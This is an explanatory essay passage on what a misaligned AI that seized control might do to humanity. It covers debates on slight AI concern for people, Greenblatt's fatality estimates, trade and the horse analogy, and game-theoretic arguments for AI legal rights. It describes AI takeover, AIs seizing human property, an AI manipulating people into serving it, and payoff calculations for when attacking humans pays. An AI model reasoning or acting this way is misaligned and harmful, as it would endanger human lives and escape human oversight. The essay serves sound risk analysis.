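Soares doubts that humans care about animals in the way Christiano's argument requires. He might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship. He argues that those who care about others usually also have opinions about what the others should be like. An AI might want to satisfy our preferences and still ruin us, for instance by granting wishes to people who hadn't thought about the consequences. If it tried to give a baby what it wanted,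 it might not let the baby grow up. Soares thinks there are many ways to care about humans, and that most of them would leave us dead or unrecognisable.

Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. If someone tries to help a creature and it hates the help, they try something else, and they don't need a complete theory of its interests to notice that it would rather not be murdered. This argument is persuasive for creatures that can talk, as humans can. Soares wrote that the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and change them in ways it preferred, and he accepted a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for that outcome.

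Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, thought an AI's kindness would change as the AI became wiser. It might decide that the people who happened to be alive were nothing special, and care about some idealised kind of human instead. Christiano replied that he didn't expect people to stop caring about existing creatures if they thought for longer, and saw no strong reason to be sure that an AI would.

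Another commenter likes chickens, loathes factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end the cruelty. But they "would not bat an eyelid" at a future without chickens. An AI that felt the same way about us might treat everyone alive very well but see no need for another generation, in which case humans would go extinct without violence.

An AI's small preferences could also include a preference for hurting humans, and if saving them takes few resources, so does mistreating them. A commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of concern for the weak couldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about us in ways that conflict with what we want, and said he was only disputing the idea that it wouldn't care at all.

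Neither Soares nor Christiano can measure an AI's concern to one part in a trillion, and Soares' case requires more confidence about it than Christiano's does. Christiano lists several ways slight concern could arise, any one of which might be enough. He accepts one counterargument, that evolution shaped human kindness while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become clever. If kindness got in the way during training, it would eventually disappear.

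### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people alive will die and there is about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He starts with deaths caused by industry. He thinks it is 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Such a motive has perhaps a 20% chance of not being enough, for example because the AI is too impatient to wait a month or because several AIs are racing each other. The chance that slight concern exists and is enough is then

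0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7.

There is also some chance of a much stronger motive, which he puts at 30%. After allowing for that and a few other things, he arrives at a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. An AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to remake them, adds about 4% to the chance of extinction, and the violence of the takeover itself adds about 5%. These come to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of humanity that dies is

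0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5.

His definition of death also includes changing people so much without their consent that they become very different people, and copying their minds into computers against their wishes. His estimate of the chance that every human dies in the ordinary sense should therefore be somewhat lower than 25%. Survival might also be grim, since he says an AI with a slight motive to spare people might still boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter.

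The 85% is the most doubtful figure. Part of it depends on the AI being paid to spare us. The payment might come from aliens it meets later, or through "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Soares has said that one version of this idea looks like "mumbojumbo" to him. A reader of the notes gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about us even a little, with most of that coming from aliens and just 1% from training. The reader argued that if people could give an AI the right kind of concern for humans, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that slight concern saves us falls from about 70% to

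0.12 × 0.8 ≈ 0.1.

The reader's argument is weaker than it sounds, because letting people live requires much less of an AI than obeying them. A system could fail to do what its makers wanted and still mildly prefer not to kill people. But the gap between 10% and 70% comes almost entirely from one guess about an AI's psychology, and nobody has good evidence for either number.

Premise 5 greatly affects the estimated chance of extinction. Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance, assuming that a takeover would be 90% likely to kill everyone. If they accept Greenblatt's 25% instead and change nothing else, their estimate falls to under 3%.

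### Trade and the price of staying alive

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them for their work, as people keep chickens for meat. The usual argument that it would do so relies on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's 1817 explanation of how two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky thinks people misuse the idea.

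| Country | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 hours for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in total, and Sylvania needs 30 + 20 = 50. Suppose Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia then makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia is faster at making both goods, but trade still saves both countries time because Freedonia's lead is bigger in buns than in hot dogs.

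By the same reasoning, people would have something to sell to a superintelligence that was better than them at every job. But Ricardo compared trading with not trading, and his result doesn't guarantee that anybody earns enough to live on. At the prices in the example, a Sylvanian earns one hot dog an hour, which buys two buns. That is a third more than the one and a half buns they could bake in an hour without trade. But if a worker has to eat three buns for every hour of work, the Sylvanians starve with or without trade.

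The example also assumes a fixed number of Freedonians, but an AI could build more workers. If a robot can do a job for $1 a day, nobody will pay a person more than $1 a day to do it, and the person can't live on that if food costs $3 a day. Food might get more expensive too, because the machines could use the land and energy needed to produce it.

Ricardo also assumed that each side keeps what it owns. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas often did better by taking land than by trading with the people who lived on it. Similarly, Soares thinks we keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful. In his view, an AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner.

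### Horses

Horses show what can happen to workers who get only food and shelter for their work. The agricultural census counted about 25 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920. In 1959, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread, it counted about 3 million, a fall of 88%.

Horses could still pull as well as before. But in the 1910s, about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland went to feeding horses and mules, and a farmer with a tractor could use that land to grow crops to sell. There were still jobs a horse could do, so comparative advantage still applied, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Nobody set out to exterminate horses, but owners sent some to slaughter and bred fewer foals.

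Horses didn't die out either. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the country had 9.2 million horses in 2005, most of them kept for riding and showing. Soares accepts this example and concludes, as he does from his other examples, that horses remain because people enjoy having them, so humans would be safe if somebody could make an AI enjoy having us.

The biggest difference between horses and people is that people can own property, including shares in the companies whose machines replace them. They can also save money and vote for pensions. If AI did all the work but people still owned the land and the machines, wages could fall to nothing, but the owners would be richer than ever. People without property would depend on charity or tax-funded support, which they could vote for.

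This difference protects us only while our property rights are enforced. After a takeover, an AI could ignore them. Having several AIs in charge might not help, because they could respect each other's property and divide ours among themselves, much as European empires signed treaties dividing up land where other people lived. So ownership is a good answer to the fear that AI will make workers worthless, but it doesn't help much in predicting what an AI would do after seizing control.

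### Servants and trading partners

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, thinks an AI would want to keep us. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), he imagines a not very bright AI deciding to turn people into its servants. It would convince them the plan was their own idea, then have them build power stations, make as many advanced chips as possible, mine rare earths and put AI in charge of their weapons. Stock jokes that people are already doing all of this, and that "we're pretty cheap too". He adds that AI has no reason to fight us for the Earth because it would be happier in space, which is cold, empty and dry.

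He is right about the present, while AI still depends on human labour. His argument is much weaker for the future, and his own account of how an AI could get rid of us shows why. The AI would wait a hundred years while people trained robots to do everything that humans do, and then switch itself off and leave the world dark. By then the robots could do the servants' work, so the servants would no longer be useful. (Turning off the power also wouldn't kill everybody, since some communities would still know how to farm without it.)

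It is also doubtful that AI systems would prefer space. Computers are harder to cool in a vacuum, because heat can leave only as radiation, whereas data centres on Earth can use air and water. Even if AI systems did prefer space, they would start on Earth and need a great deal of industry to leave.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using law to make peace profitable. They argue that under present law humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better at peace than if both attacked. In this made-up example, the first number in each pair is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets.

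| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking it and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals over a long time. Salib and Goldstein compare this to trade between countries, which tends to keep them at peace because each has more to gain from continued trade than from war.

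Suppose that trade with humans is worth 1 unit a year to an AI, and that it values each year 5% less than the one before. Peace is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

If victory in a war would be worth 10, the AI is better off trading. But if machines improve until trade with humans is worth only 0.1 a year, peace is worth 2 and the AI is better off attacking. Legal rights make trade possible, but they don't ensure that humans have enough to offer. The rights also have to be in place before a takeover, because an AI that already controls everything doesn't need human courts.

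Salib and Goldstein argue that protecting AIs from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would by itself have little effect on human safety. A commentary published by LawAI explains that people cannot credibly promise to keep honouring such protection, especially as AI becomes more capable. Even if the AI believed the promise, the protection would solve only some versions of the dilemma. A contract is easier to trust because each side can see after every small deal whether the other has kept its word.

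### Which assumptions lead to which outcome

People disagree about premise 5 mostly because they make different assumptions about how much the AI cares about us, how much it wants and whether it needs us.

| What the AI is like | What would probably happen to people |
|---|---|
| It doesn't care about us, can do without us and wants all the resources it can reach | Extinction |
| It can do without us but cares slightly more than it costs to spare us | A protected remnant, whose conditions depend on what form the care takes |
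| It doesn't care about us, but people do something more cheaply than machines can | Farming, with as many people as the work requires |
| It gains more from dealing with us than from taking what we have, or has modest goals that don't get in our way | Coexistence |

The same AI could move from one row to another. If it took over while its robots were still clumsy, it might keep billions of people at work at first. Once the robots could replace those people, their survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them at all, and they could no longer bargain.
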